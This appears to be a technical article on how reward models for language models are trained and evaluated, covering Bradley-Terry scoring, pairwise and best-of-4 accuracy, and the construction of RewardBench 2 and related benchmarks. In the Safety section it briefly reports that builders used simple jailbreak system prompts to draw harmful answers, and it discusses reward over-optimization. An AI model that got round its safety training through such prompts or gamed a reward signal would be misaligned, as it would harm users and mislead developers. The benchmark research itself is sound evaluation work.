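# Evaluating reward models with hard preference benchmarks: several rejected responses, filtered prompts and what accuracy shows

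## Reward models and the accuracy test

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models rely on this score for qualities that a short program cannot check directly, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Researchers test a reward model on responses whose relative quality they already know, usually by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better response the higher score.

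Most reward models begin as language models. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and uses it to predict the next word fragment. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a small linear layer maps the representation of the prompt and response together to one score. The score has no unit and no fixed range. Some developers instead prompt an ordinary language model, called an LLM judge, to rate or rank the responses without training a reward model.

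### What the scores are for

The simpler of the two main uses is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system keeps the response with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this procedure leaves the language model unchanged. It uses extra computation on each answer and relies on the reward model to pick well.

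The other use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does change the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy generates a response to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The loop runs over many batches of prompts. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $\pi$ for the policy and $r(x,y)$ for the score, training seeks the policy that maximizes

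$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, in which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for quality. Optimizing the policy too strongly for the score can produce poor responses that still score well, a problem Lambert discusses as over-optimization.

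In best-of-N sampling, a reward model's mistake leads to a worse choice among responses the language model would have produced anyway. In RLHF, a mistake that recurs across prompts can change the policy itself. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, for example, the policy can learn to write long answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

People find it hard to grade responses on a consistent numerical scale and easier to say which of two they prefer. Training data for reward models therefore usually consists of comparisons: a prompt, a chosen response (the one labelled better) and a rejected response (the one labelled worse). To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. With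 strengths written as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can take any value, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

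Training looks for the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable. That amounts to minimizing, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected one scores higher.

In a made-up example, a reward model gives three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, scores of 2, 1 and −1. The gap between A and B is 1, so the model's probability that A beats B is $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and the loss with A chosen and B rejected is about 0.31. For B over C, the gap is 2, the probability 0.88 and the loss 0.13. For A over C, the gap is 3, the probability 0.95 and the loss 0.05. If C were labeled the better response in that last pair, the loss would be 3.05.

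Adding 10 to every score gives 12, 11 and 9. The gaps are still 1, 2 and 3, so every probability and every loss stays the same, and the training data give no reason to prefer one set of scores to the other. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that such shifts also leave pairwise accuracy and best-of-N choices unchanged. Doubling the original scores to 4, 2 and −2 keeps the ranking but raises the probability that A beats B from 0.73 to 0.88, which changes the losses.

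### Pairwise accuracy

Accuracy discards the size of the gaps and keeps only their direction. Pairwise accuracy is the share of chosen-rejected pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, which gives, for a set $S$ of pairs,

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x,y_c)>r(x,y_r)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y_c)=r(x,y_r)]\Big),$$

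where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here is the calculation on five invented pairs, each from a different prompt.

| Pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 3.5, so the accuracy is 3.5/5, or 70%. If ties earned no credit, it would be 60%. The choice of rule hardly matters for a reward model that outputs long decimals, because exact ties are rare, but it can matter a lot for an LLM judge that rates responses with whole numbers from 1 to 10.

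The chosen response in pair 3 scores lower than the rejected responses in pairs 1, 2, 4 and 5, but the pair still counts as correct because accuracy compares only responses to the same prompt. Pairs 2 and 3 count equally, although the gap is 0.7 in one and 3.0 in the other. The near miss in pair 5 lowers accuracy as much as a large error would. A reward model that scored at random would average 50% accuracy.

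### Preference and correctness

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing why one response was labelled "chosen". The label may reflect the preference of a person or an LLM judge, or it may reflect correctness, meaning that the answer matched a known solution, the code passed its tests, or the response kept to a word limit that a program could check.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) with a preference part and a correctness part. For the preference part, they took 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the response they prefer. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the accuracy measure leaves out ties. For the correctness part, they drew prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics,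 science, coding and instruction following, and had a language model answer each prompt 32 times. The tests' own checking procedures marked every response right or wrong. To measure pairwise accuracy, they sampled five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

Human annotators disagree about preferences, which limits how high any reward model can score. If readers split 65 to 35 over every pair in a test, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly drawn reader only 65% of the time. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling of several older preference test sets at between 60 and 70% for this reason. A score of 66% might therefore be nearly perfect on one test and mediocre on another. LLM judges give more uniform labels, but Lambert and colleagues warn of known biases, including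 biases toward long responses and toward text that resembles the judge's own.

Correctness labels avoid most of this, but they cover only what a procedure can check. They also depend on the assumption, which Frick and colleagues state, that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That assumption is reasonably safe for a mathematics problem, but less obviously so for a response that follows a formatting instruction and is otherwise poor, or for one that reaches the right multiple-choice option through nonsensical reasoning.

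The two kinds of label can also rank the same reward models differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results on both parts of PPE. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores higher than OffsetBias, a model of the same size, on the human votes (60.6% to 59.2%), but lower on correctness, which uses checked answers (60.6% to 64.1%).

A label is not tied to a particular training method. For example, developers can train a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the loss has the same form as it does with human votes.

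### The first RewardBench and the case for harder tests

Until 2024 developers mostly tested reward models on data held back from earlier RLHF projects, with the low ceilings just described. Lambert and colleagues then released RewardBench, the first benchmark made for comparing reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in four main sections, each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and it counts a success only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. (The original overall score also included older preference test sets, at half weight.)

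The sections differ a lot in difficulty. Part of the Chat section compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest language models, with responses from Alpaca 7B, a small and much weaker model. The code pairs in the Reasoning section contain a working program and one with a bug, and the two often differ by only a word fragment or two. Chat Hard includes pairs in which the rejected response is fluent but answers a slightly different question. In the Safety section, the chosen response is mostly a refusal of a dangerous or offensive request, but for harmless prompts that contain alarming words, it is the response that helps.

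Some of the benchmark was easy from the start. FsfairX had the best Chat score in the 2024 results, 99.4%, which is two mistakes on 358 prompts, but it scored 65.1% on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat and 31.3% on one set of 134 Chat Hard pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the rejected, off-topic responses in that set must have had some feature that the model systematically scored higher.

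Newer models closed much of that gap. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a comparison in which the leading reward model averages 93.6% over the four sections and reaches 89.7% on Chat Hard. Its lead over the next model is half a point. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that an ordinary LLM judge built on GPT-4o scores above 97% on every code subset. Each subset has 164 pairs, so a better judge could gain at most about five pairs on any of them. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from chance or the effect of a few bad labels.

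Higher RewardBench scores also did not reliably go with better results on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that, as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed flat. For example, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0% on RewardBench, while the smallest of their own models, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 85.2%. Yet the small model has the higher average on the other six benchmarks, at 68.6% to 67.0%. It does not win on all six, and Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own model looking good, but a nearly ten-point lead on RewardBench should have predicted better results elsewhere. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, which suggests that part of the rise in scores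 came from many teams refining the same approach.

These results showed a need for tests that leave reward models more room to improve. RewardBench 2 is one such test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench.

A benchmark can produce lower scores without being a better test. Wrong labels also lower scores, because a reward model loses credit when it ranks the responses correctly. Only checking the items can show how often this happens. Even if the items are sound, a comparison between two models may be unfair, for instance if the builders kept a prompt because one of the two had failed on it. A sound and fair test may still be a poor predictor of how a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling or RLHF. Frick and colleagues consider the ultimate test of a reward model to be the quality of the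 language model trained with it. That test requires training and evaluating a new language model for every candidate reward model, so developers mostly look at accuracy first.

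## How a benchmark with several rejected responses is built

Most items in RewardBench 2 consist of a prompt, one chosen response and three rejected ones, and a reward model gets credit when it scores the chosen response above all three. The builders therefore have to be sure that the chosen response is right and that all three rejected ones are wrong. If a rejected response is actually right, a good reward model can score it above the chosen one and get no credit for the item.

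### Where the prompts come from

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from WildChat, a project that collects real conversations between people and language models with the users' consent. WildChat had not released the conversations they used.

New prompts matter because researchers usually test a benchmark by checking whether reward models that score well on it also give good results on standard evaluations of language models. If the benchmark shares prompts with those evaluations, a reward model trained on the shared prompts can do well on both, so the agreement is little evidence of how it handles new prompts. Most earlier benchmarks had this weakness. Malik and colleagues used software from the Tulu 3 language model project to compare their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations, and made sure that none overlapped. This protection weakens after publication, when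 anyone can train on the benchmark.

RewardBench 2 sorted its prompts using QuRater, a model that rates text quality, a topic classifier and manual inspection. This produced around 3,000 good candidates. Further checking and filtering removed more than a third of them, and the remaining prompts cover six domains.

| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | What makes a response wrong | Check on the labels |
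|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Users | A factual error | Two LLM judges |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Users, plus an added constraint | It breaks the constraint | A program, then a person |
| Math | 183 | Users | A wrong answer | Majority vote and an LLM grader, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing test set | It complies where it should decline | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a person |
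| Focus | 495 | Users | It answers a slightly different prompt | A person checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | The builders | It is not among the several correct answers | A person |

### Right and wrong responses, domain by domain

For Factuality, the builders collected some responses from language models that simply answered the prompt, and others from models instructed to make subtle factual errors by an extra system prompt, which is placed before the user's text. GPT-4o then labeled each response accurate or inaccurate, and the builders combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. In one item, about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, a rejected response describes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

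As a second check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read all four responses and picked the most accurate. The builders discarded the item unless Claude picked the one that GPT-4o had marked accurate, which removed about 30% of the items. This label filter is useful, but it tests the chosen response more thoroughly than the rejected ones. If GPT-4o wrongly marks a sound response as inaccurate, the item still stays in the benchmark as long as Claude rates the chosen response slightly more accurate. Both judges may also make the same factual error. The builders checked only a sample of the Factuality items by hand, so this domain depends more on LLM judges than any other domain does.

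Precise Instruction Following needs less judgment because a short program, called a verifier function, tests whether a response obeys a constraint that the builders added to the user's prompt, such as answering without the letter u. The constraints come from IFBench, a test of instruction following for language models. Some constraints only suit certain prompts (a rule about variable names is only relevant to code), so the builders matched them to prompts by hand. Each item has one response that passes the test and three that fail. In a typical item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji after every sentence, and a rejected response puts three emojis after its last sentence and none after the others.

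A response must both answer the question and obey the constraint. If a weak model writes a poor answer that obeys the constraint, and a strong model writes an excellent answer that breaks it once, people could reasonably disagree about which is better. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, which keeps general quality roughly equal. They also dropped constraints that spoil almost any answer, such as a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Finally, they read each item to confirm that obeying the constraint had not made the chosen response a worse answer.

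The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a language model should decline, wholly or in part. GPT-4o judged the responses using a separate rubric for each type of request, and the rubrics accept a partial refusal where appropriate. The builders left out four types on which developers disagree or may change their minds: subjective matters, requests beyond a model's input or output formats, underspecified questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. They then checked every item by hand.

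Wrong responses were scarce in this domain because most recent language models correctly decline the CoCoNot requests. The builders therefore used a pool of twelve models that included small ones, older ones and dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, which they chose for its low safety. The pool still produced too few wrong responses, so they added simple jailbreaks, which are system prompts that get around a model's safety training. One request in this domain asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and mentions infection and scarring, while the rejected ones give instructions.

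Malik and colleagues describe each Safety item in RewardBench 2 as having one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would get the whole domain right. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including harmless prompts that sound alarming. A high Safety score on RewardBench 2 is good evidence that a reward model penalizes dangerous help, but it doesn't show whether the model also penalizes needless refusals.

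Focus works like part of the older benchmark's Chat Hard section. A language model rewrites a user's prompt slightly, other models answer the rewritten version, and their answers become the rejected responses to the original. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the three rejected responses could be good essays, but they instead discuss how the bombings affected international relations, how they affected the environment, and how American public opinion changed.

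The builders knew which prompt had produced each response, so they checked that the method worked and did not filter individual items. Some labels may be wrong, for instance where the rewritten prompt was so close to the original that its response answered both. There cannot be many of these, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in the published results, gets 98.4% of Focus items right. It could hardly do that if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

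The builders wrote the Ties items themselves, with some help from AI models. These questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have several equally good answers, so they have their own scoring rule.

### A Math item from start to finish

One Math prompt gives the angles of triangle ABC as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. Eight language models, some specialized in mathematics, each answered every prompt in this domain five times, producing 40 responses per prompt. The sampling was random enough to make the attempts differ.

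The prompts came from ordinary users, so the builders had no answer key. They provisionally treated the most common final answer among the responses as correct, and used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to check whether each response agreed with it. They then picked one response that matched and three that did not.

In the finished item, the chosen response concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene because all three angles are below 90° and no two are equal. All three rejected responses call it obtuse. One states that 80° is greater than 90°. Another correctly identifies 80° as the largest angle but wrongly concludes that this makes the triangle obtuse. The item therefore tests whether a reward model detects the same mistake in three different wordings.

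This question also shows why a person had to check the result. A response that says only "acute" or only "scalene" is correct, but an automatic comparison with "acute scalene" could mark it as wrong, and it could then have ended up among the rejected responses. Rounding, units and long answers caused similar trouble, and the language model's grading was imperfect too. The majority can also be wrong. Malik and colleagues therefore checked all 183 Math items by hand.

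### Which prompts can become items

A prompt becomes a benchmark item only if the language models in the pool produce at least one right response and at least three wrong ones. This requirement filters prompts by difficulty even without a set threshold. It excludes prompts that every model answers correctly, because they give no rejected responses, and prompts that no model answers correctly, because they give no chosen response.

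A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each of $n$ responses to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least one correct and three incorrect responses is

$$P(\text{item})=1-(1-p)^n-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{\,n-k}.$$

The first subtracted term is the chance that no response is correct, and the sum is the chance that two or fewer are incorrect. With 40 responses, as in the Math domain, the formula gives these values.

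| Probability that a response is correct | Chance that the prompt can yield an item |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 99% | under 1% |

The figures are lopsided because an item needs three wrong responses and only one right one. A prompt the pool solves 99% of the time almost never qualifies, while one it solves 1% of the time qualifies in a third of cases. In the Math domain, though, the majority vote makes the hardest prompts less likely to be kept. If only two of 40 responses are correct, the most common answer is probably wrong, and the person checking the item has to fix it or discard it. The prompts most likely to be kept are those the pool often gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

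Real responses are not independent. Five attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, and models differ in strength. A prompt that the strong models always solve and the weak ones always miss easily yields an item, although the average success rate alone would make this seem unlikely. The contents of the benchmark therefore depend on which models are in the pool. Including weaker models lets in easier prompts, as the Safety domain shows, and rebuilding the benchmark with much stronger models would remove many of the current prompts because no model would get them wrong.

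This selection is based on how hard prompts are for the models that write responses. A prompt that is hard to answer can still give an item that is easy to judge, for example if the wrong responses are obviously confused.

### Natural errors and induced errors

Malik and colleagues compared the two sources of wrong responses in the Factuality domain by making trial versions in which the rejected responses were all natural errors, all errors induced by a system prompt, or a mixture. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. They think this is because reward models are good at detecting induced errors, perhaps because a model told to plant a mistake tends to plant a noticeable one, like the cricket bonus.

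In best-of-N sampling and RLHF, errors are natural, meaning that the policy makes them without being told to. A test with only natural errors would be closer to actual use but smaller, because current language models do not produce enough wrong answers to many prompts. The builders used 213 natural and 269 induced cases, which add up to 482, slightly more than the 475 items in the final count. Induced errors are the easier type and make up more than half of the domain, so a Factuality score probably makes a reward model look somewhat better than it is.

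In 2024, Frick and colleagues raised a related objection to induced errors. If builders change a prompt or damage a good response to force a mistake, they also influence what mistakes look like, and a reward model may learn to recognize signs of the procedure. The trial with Factuality supports this objection. It applies even more to Focus, where every rejected response comes from a deliberately altered prompt.

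The builders also tested whether the four Factuality responses should come from one language model or several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores from the different versions correlated above 0.85. They therefore drew responses at random from the whole pool, as in most other domains. They did not do this for Precise Instruction Following, because a response there can fail the constraint and still be the better answer overall. This is much less of a problem in Factuality, where the failure is a false statement.

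### Reward models and their base models' outputs

Bias is another reason to use a mixed pool. LLM judges favor text like their own, and Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models do too. They found that a reward model scores the outputs of its base model, the language model it was trained from, slightly higher than other reward models do.

For this test, they gave 977 prompts to eight language models and collected one response per prompt from each. They then scored all eight responses to each prompt with reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families. Since each reward model has its own scale, they converted the scores for each prompt into ranks and averaged the ranks over all prompts.

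The eight models differ in quality, and a good reward model from any family should rank the better ones higher. The comparison controls for this by using the same responses with each reward model. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the same pattern held for the other two families. The differences were small but statistically significant.

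The effect of the base model remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data. Training data could otherwise have explained the result, because one of the two training sets contained responses written by Tulu, and reward models trained on that set ranked Tulu's responses higher.

The source of a benchmark's responses can favor some reward models over others. If Llama wrote all the chosen responses and other models wrote the rejected ones, reward models built on Llama would get a few more items right than they should. If Llama wrote the rejected responses, those reward models would get a few more items wrong. With three rejected responses per item, there are three chances for an undeservedly high score to put a rejected response above the chosen one.

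Malik and colleagues address this by collecting responses from 20 language models from many developers, so that no single family dominates. This should reduce the problem but does not remove it, because stronger models still write a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) drew three correct and three incorrect mathematics solutions per problem at random from a similar pool. GPT-4o had written 12.8% of the correct solutions and 5.7% of the incorrect ones, so a reward model that favoured its style would have had a small advantage. Taking all four responses to a prompt from one model, as in Precise Instruction Following, avoids the problem because any boost from that model's style applies to all of them.

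### Three designs from 2024

Three benchmarks with several rejected responses appeared in October 2024, before RewardBench 2. Each used a different method to obtain its wrong responses and labels.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to address a flaw in the first RewardBench. Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by a version of GPT-4 trained without RLHF. People tend to skip steps, and the human solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments), against 407 for machine-generated solutions. A reward model could therefore often distinguish the two without evaluating the mathematics.

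RewardMATH has one correct and nine incorrect solutions for each problem. According to *AceMath* (2024), which uses the benchmark to test its own reward models, the problems come from MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite of the human one, which makes it more like the incorrect solutions. A slight difference remains because GPT-4 writes every correct solution, while mostly other models write the incorrect ones.

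Kim and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, tested such choices directly by building 16 versions of a mathematics benchmark from the same problems and running 14 reward models on them. They also measured how badly each reward model over-optimizes. As the model picks the best of more and more responses, up to 1,024, over-optimization is the gap between the improvement in its own scores and the actual improvement in correct answers. A good benchmark should predict this gap, so they calculated how much of the variation in over-optimization each version's scores explained.

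When the chosen solutions were human-written and the rejected ones came from randomly selected models, the scores explained 25% of the variation. Replacing the human solutions with rewrites by GPT-4o, and changing nothing else, raised this to 82%. Drawing the rejected solutions from a single model lowered it to 68% with Qwen1.5-7B and 50% with Gemma-2-27B. These figures are for one of the two policies in the study, and those for the other are lower but follow the same pattern.

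The remaining trace of GPT-4 style seems to do little harm in this setting. The version built like RewardMATH, with one rewritten solution against nine incorrect ones, explained 94% of the variation, and so did a version in which the correct solutions also came from randomly selected models. The evidence covers only 14 reward models and only mathematics, and over-optimization is just one aspect of how a reward model performs in use, but the large increase from changing the chosen solutions alone is hard to dismiss.

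Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built RMB mainly from public WildChat conversations. It covers a much wider range of prompts, from translation and role play to requests for help with crimes. The paper's tables list 3,155 prompts. Fourteen language models, from the top to the bottom of the public rankings, wrote the responses. Few of the prompts have a checkable answer, so GPT-4 supplied the labels. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good response should have, then rated every response from 1 to 5 according to how many of those features it had.

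Zhou and colleagues turned these ratings into 17,131 pairs and 3,786 longer lists. They kept a pair only if the two ratings were less than 2.5 points apart, which excludes the most obvious cases. A list has one winner and at least two losers with lower ratings. The winner does not have to be a good response. If four responses to a prompt are rated 5, 3, 2 and 1, the one rated 3 can be the winner in a list with the last two. "Chosen" in RMB therefore means that GPT-4 rated the response higher than these particular alternatives, whereas in most of RewardBench 2 it means that the response met a standard and the others failed it.

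To test the labels, Zhou and colleagues had three people compare responses from a sample of pairs. GPT-4's labels matched their judgments 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. For the first RewardBench, they found similar agreement on helpfulness (74.8%) but much higher agreement on harmlessness (89.1%). RewardBench's harmlessness pairs only compare a refusal with a harmful answer, whereas RMB also compares pairs of harmless responses. Even a reward model that agreed perfectly with people would be marked wrong on a good number of RMB's items.

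The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) takes its prompts from tests that are also used to check the answers. Frick and colleagues collected 81,760 responses, 32 for each of 2,555 prompts. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two open models, one from the Llama 3 family and one from the Gemma 2 family, wrote the responses, but all 32 responses to any one prompt came from the same model.

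Sampling all of a prompt's responses from one model makes the test resemble best-of-N sampling from a single policy. The errors are natural, and the right and wrong responses have a similar style. A reward model's bias toward responses from its own base model doesn't affect comparisons within a prompt. The ratio of correct to incorrect responses varies from prompt to prompt.

Frick and colleagues also selected prompts explicitly, whereas RewardBench 2 does so implicitly. They dropped any prompt on which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong. They then dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, with some exceptions for tests with very few valid options. In most cases, a prompt therefore stayed in only if between 4 and 28 of its responses were correct. They set the lower limit partly because a model can pick the right multiple-choice option by luck.

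| Benchmark | Prompts | Responses in an item | Writers of the responses | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | MATH500 problems | 1 correct, 9 incorrect | GPT-4 for the correct one, various models for the others | Known solutions |
| RMB | Mostly public WildChat conversations | 1 winner, at least 2 losers | 14 models | Ratings by GPT-4 |
| PPE, correctness part | Five existing tests | 32, with a varying number correct | One model per prompt, four in all | The tests' own checks |
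| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unreleased conversations | 1 chosen, 3 rejected, except in Ties | 20 models | Differs by domain |

PPE gets reliable labels by reusing public tests. Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid those prompts in RewardBench 2 because developers also use the tests to evaluate language models, and a reward model may have been trained on the questions. New prompts from real users carry less of that risk, but they come without answers. Malik and colleagues had to supply the answers themselves, so their labels come from a mixture of programs, votes, LLM judges and manual reading.

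## Scoring one chosen response against several rejected ones

The main measure in RewardBench 2 is best-of-4 accuracy, the share of items on which the chosen response scores higher than all three rejected ones. For $N$ items, with $y_{i,1}$, $y_{i,2}$ and $y_{i,3}$ as the rejected responses to prompt $x_i$ and $y_{i,c}$ as the chosen one, it is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_{i,c})>\max_{j}\,r(x_i,y_{i,j})\Big].$$

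Random scoring ranks the chosen response first 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues see this low baseline as an advantage because it leaves 75 points between guessing and a perfect score, compared with 50 on a pairwise test. A model can score below chance. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained a few reward models on reversed preferences, and the worst averaged 6.1%.

One could also average the three pairwise comparisons between the chosen response and each rejected one. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected ones score 2.5, 0.4 and −1.0. The reward model scores the chosen response higher in two of the three comparisons, so its pairwise accuracy on this item is 67%, but it gets no best-of-4 credit.

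### How far pairwise accuracy determines best-of-4 accuracy

Let $w$ be how many of the three rejected responses the chosen one outscores. An item earns a credit of $w/3$ toward pairwise accuracy. Its credit toward best-of-4 accuracy is 1 if $w=3$ and 0 otherwise, which is always at least $w-2$ and at most $w/3$.

| Comparisons won ($w$) | $w-2$ | Best-of-4 credit | $w/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
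| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Write $q$ for the mean pairwise accuracy. The average of $w$ over all items is then $3q$, and averaging each column gives

$$\max(0,\;3q-2)\;\le\; B\;\le\; q.$$

A pairwise accuracy of 90% is consistent with any best-of-4 accuracy from 70% to 90%. Best-of-4 accuracy is 90% if the reward model gets all three comparisons wrong whenever it fails an item, and 70% if it gets only one wrong each time.

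Here are two invented reward models on ten prompts. Each makes six mistakes in 30 comparisons.

| | Prompts with no mistakes | Prompts with one mistake | Prompts with three mistakes | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% | 40% |

If someone used these models to pick one of the four responses, model A would pick the right one on eight prompts and model B on four. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show this difference. Best-of-4 accuracy does, but it treats a narrow failure against one rejected response the same as a failure against all three.

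The inequality also helps interpret the drop in scores from the first RewardBench to RewardBench 2. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% on the original, which uses pairs, and averages 74.5% on the five RewardBench 2 domains that use best-of-4 accuracy. Its pairwise accuracy on those domains could be anywhere from 74.5% to 91.5%, so the drop of over 20 points might correspond to a pairwise drop of less than four points. The new items are harder for this model, but the change in scoring rule may account for much of the difference.

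With $k$ rejected responses, the lower limit becomes $1-k(1-q)$, or zero if that is negative. RewardMATH has nine rejected solutions per problem, so a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy could score as low as 10% on it.

### Why cubing does not work

The three comparisons in best-of-4 scoring are not independent, because the same chosen response takes part in all of them. Estimating best-of-4 accuracy as $q^3$, where $q$ is the chance of winning one comparison, wrongly assumes that they are. For random scores this estimate is 12.5%, half the true figure of 25%.

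With random scores, the chosen response beats the first rejected one with probability 1/2. If it does, its score is probably above average, so its chance of beating the second rises to 2/3. If it beats both, its chance of beating the third is 3/4. The probability that it beats all three is the product of these, 1/4.

Differences in difficulty between prompts have a similar effect. Suppose a reward model wins every comparison on half the prompts, and wins each comparison on the other half independently with probability 60%. Its pairwise accuracy is 80%, and cubing that gives 51%. Its actual best-of-4 accuracy is about 61%, the average of 100% and 21.6% (0.6³).

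Cubing the pairwise accuracy usually gives an estimate that is too low, but it can also give one that is too high. Model B above scores 40%, where cubing predicts 51%, because each of its mistakes falls on a different prompt.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a new reward model's accuracy on RMB with different numbers of candidates. On helpfulness, the model picks the right response 80.0% of the time from two candidates and 68.2% of the time from three. On harmlessness, accuracy falls from 74.5% to 62.5%. If the prompts are the same in both cases, independent comparisons would have given 64.0% on helpfulness and 55.5% on harmlessness with three candidates. Both three-candidate results are within the possible range and several points above these estimates.

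### Exact match over a ranking

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) use a stricter measure for CheemsBench, a test of reward models on Chinese text. Each prompt has five responses. Human annotators compared them three at a time in five overlapping groups, and an algorithm combined their judgments into one ranking. When the judgments formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the algorithm ranked those responses as tied. Five responses make ten pairs, but CheemsBench leaves out ties and has about seven pairs per prompt.

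Exact match is the share of prompts on which a reward model gets all of these pairs right. If there are no ties, a random ordering of five responses has a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely correct. On prompts from public datasets, the reward model that Wen and colleagues trained has a pairwise accuracy of 85.7% but an exact match of 50.8%.

The two measures can rank models differently. On CheemsBench's prompts from real users, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on pairwise accuracy (73.1% to 72.7%) but lower on exact match (25.8% to 30.0%). GPT-4o makes about as many pairwise mistakes as Skywork-Critic, but on fewer prompts.

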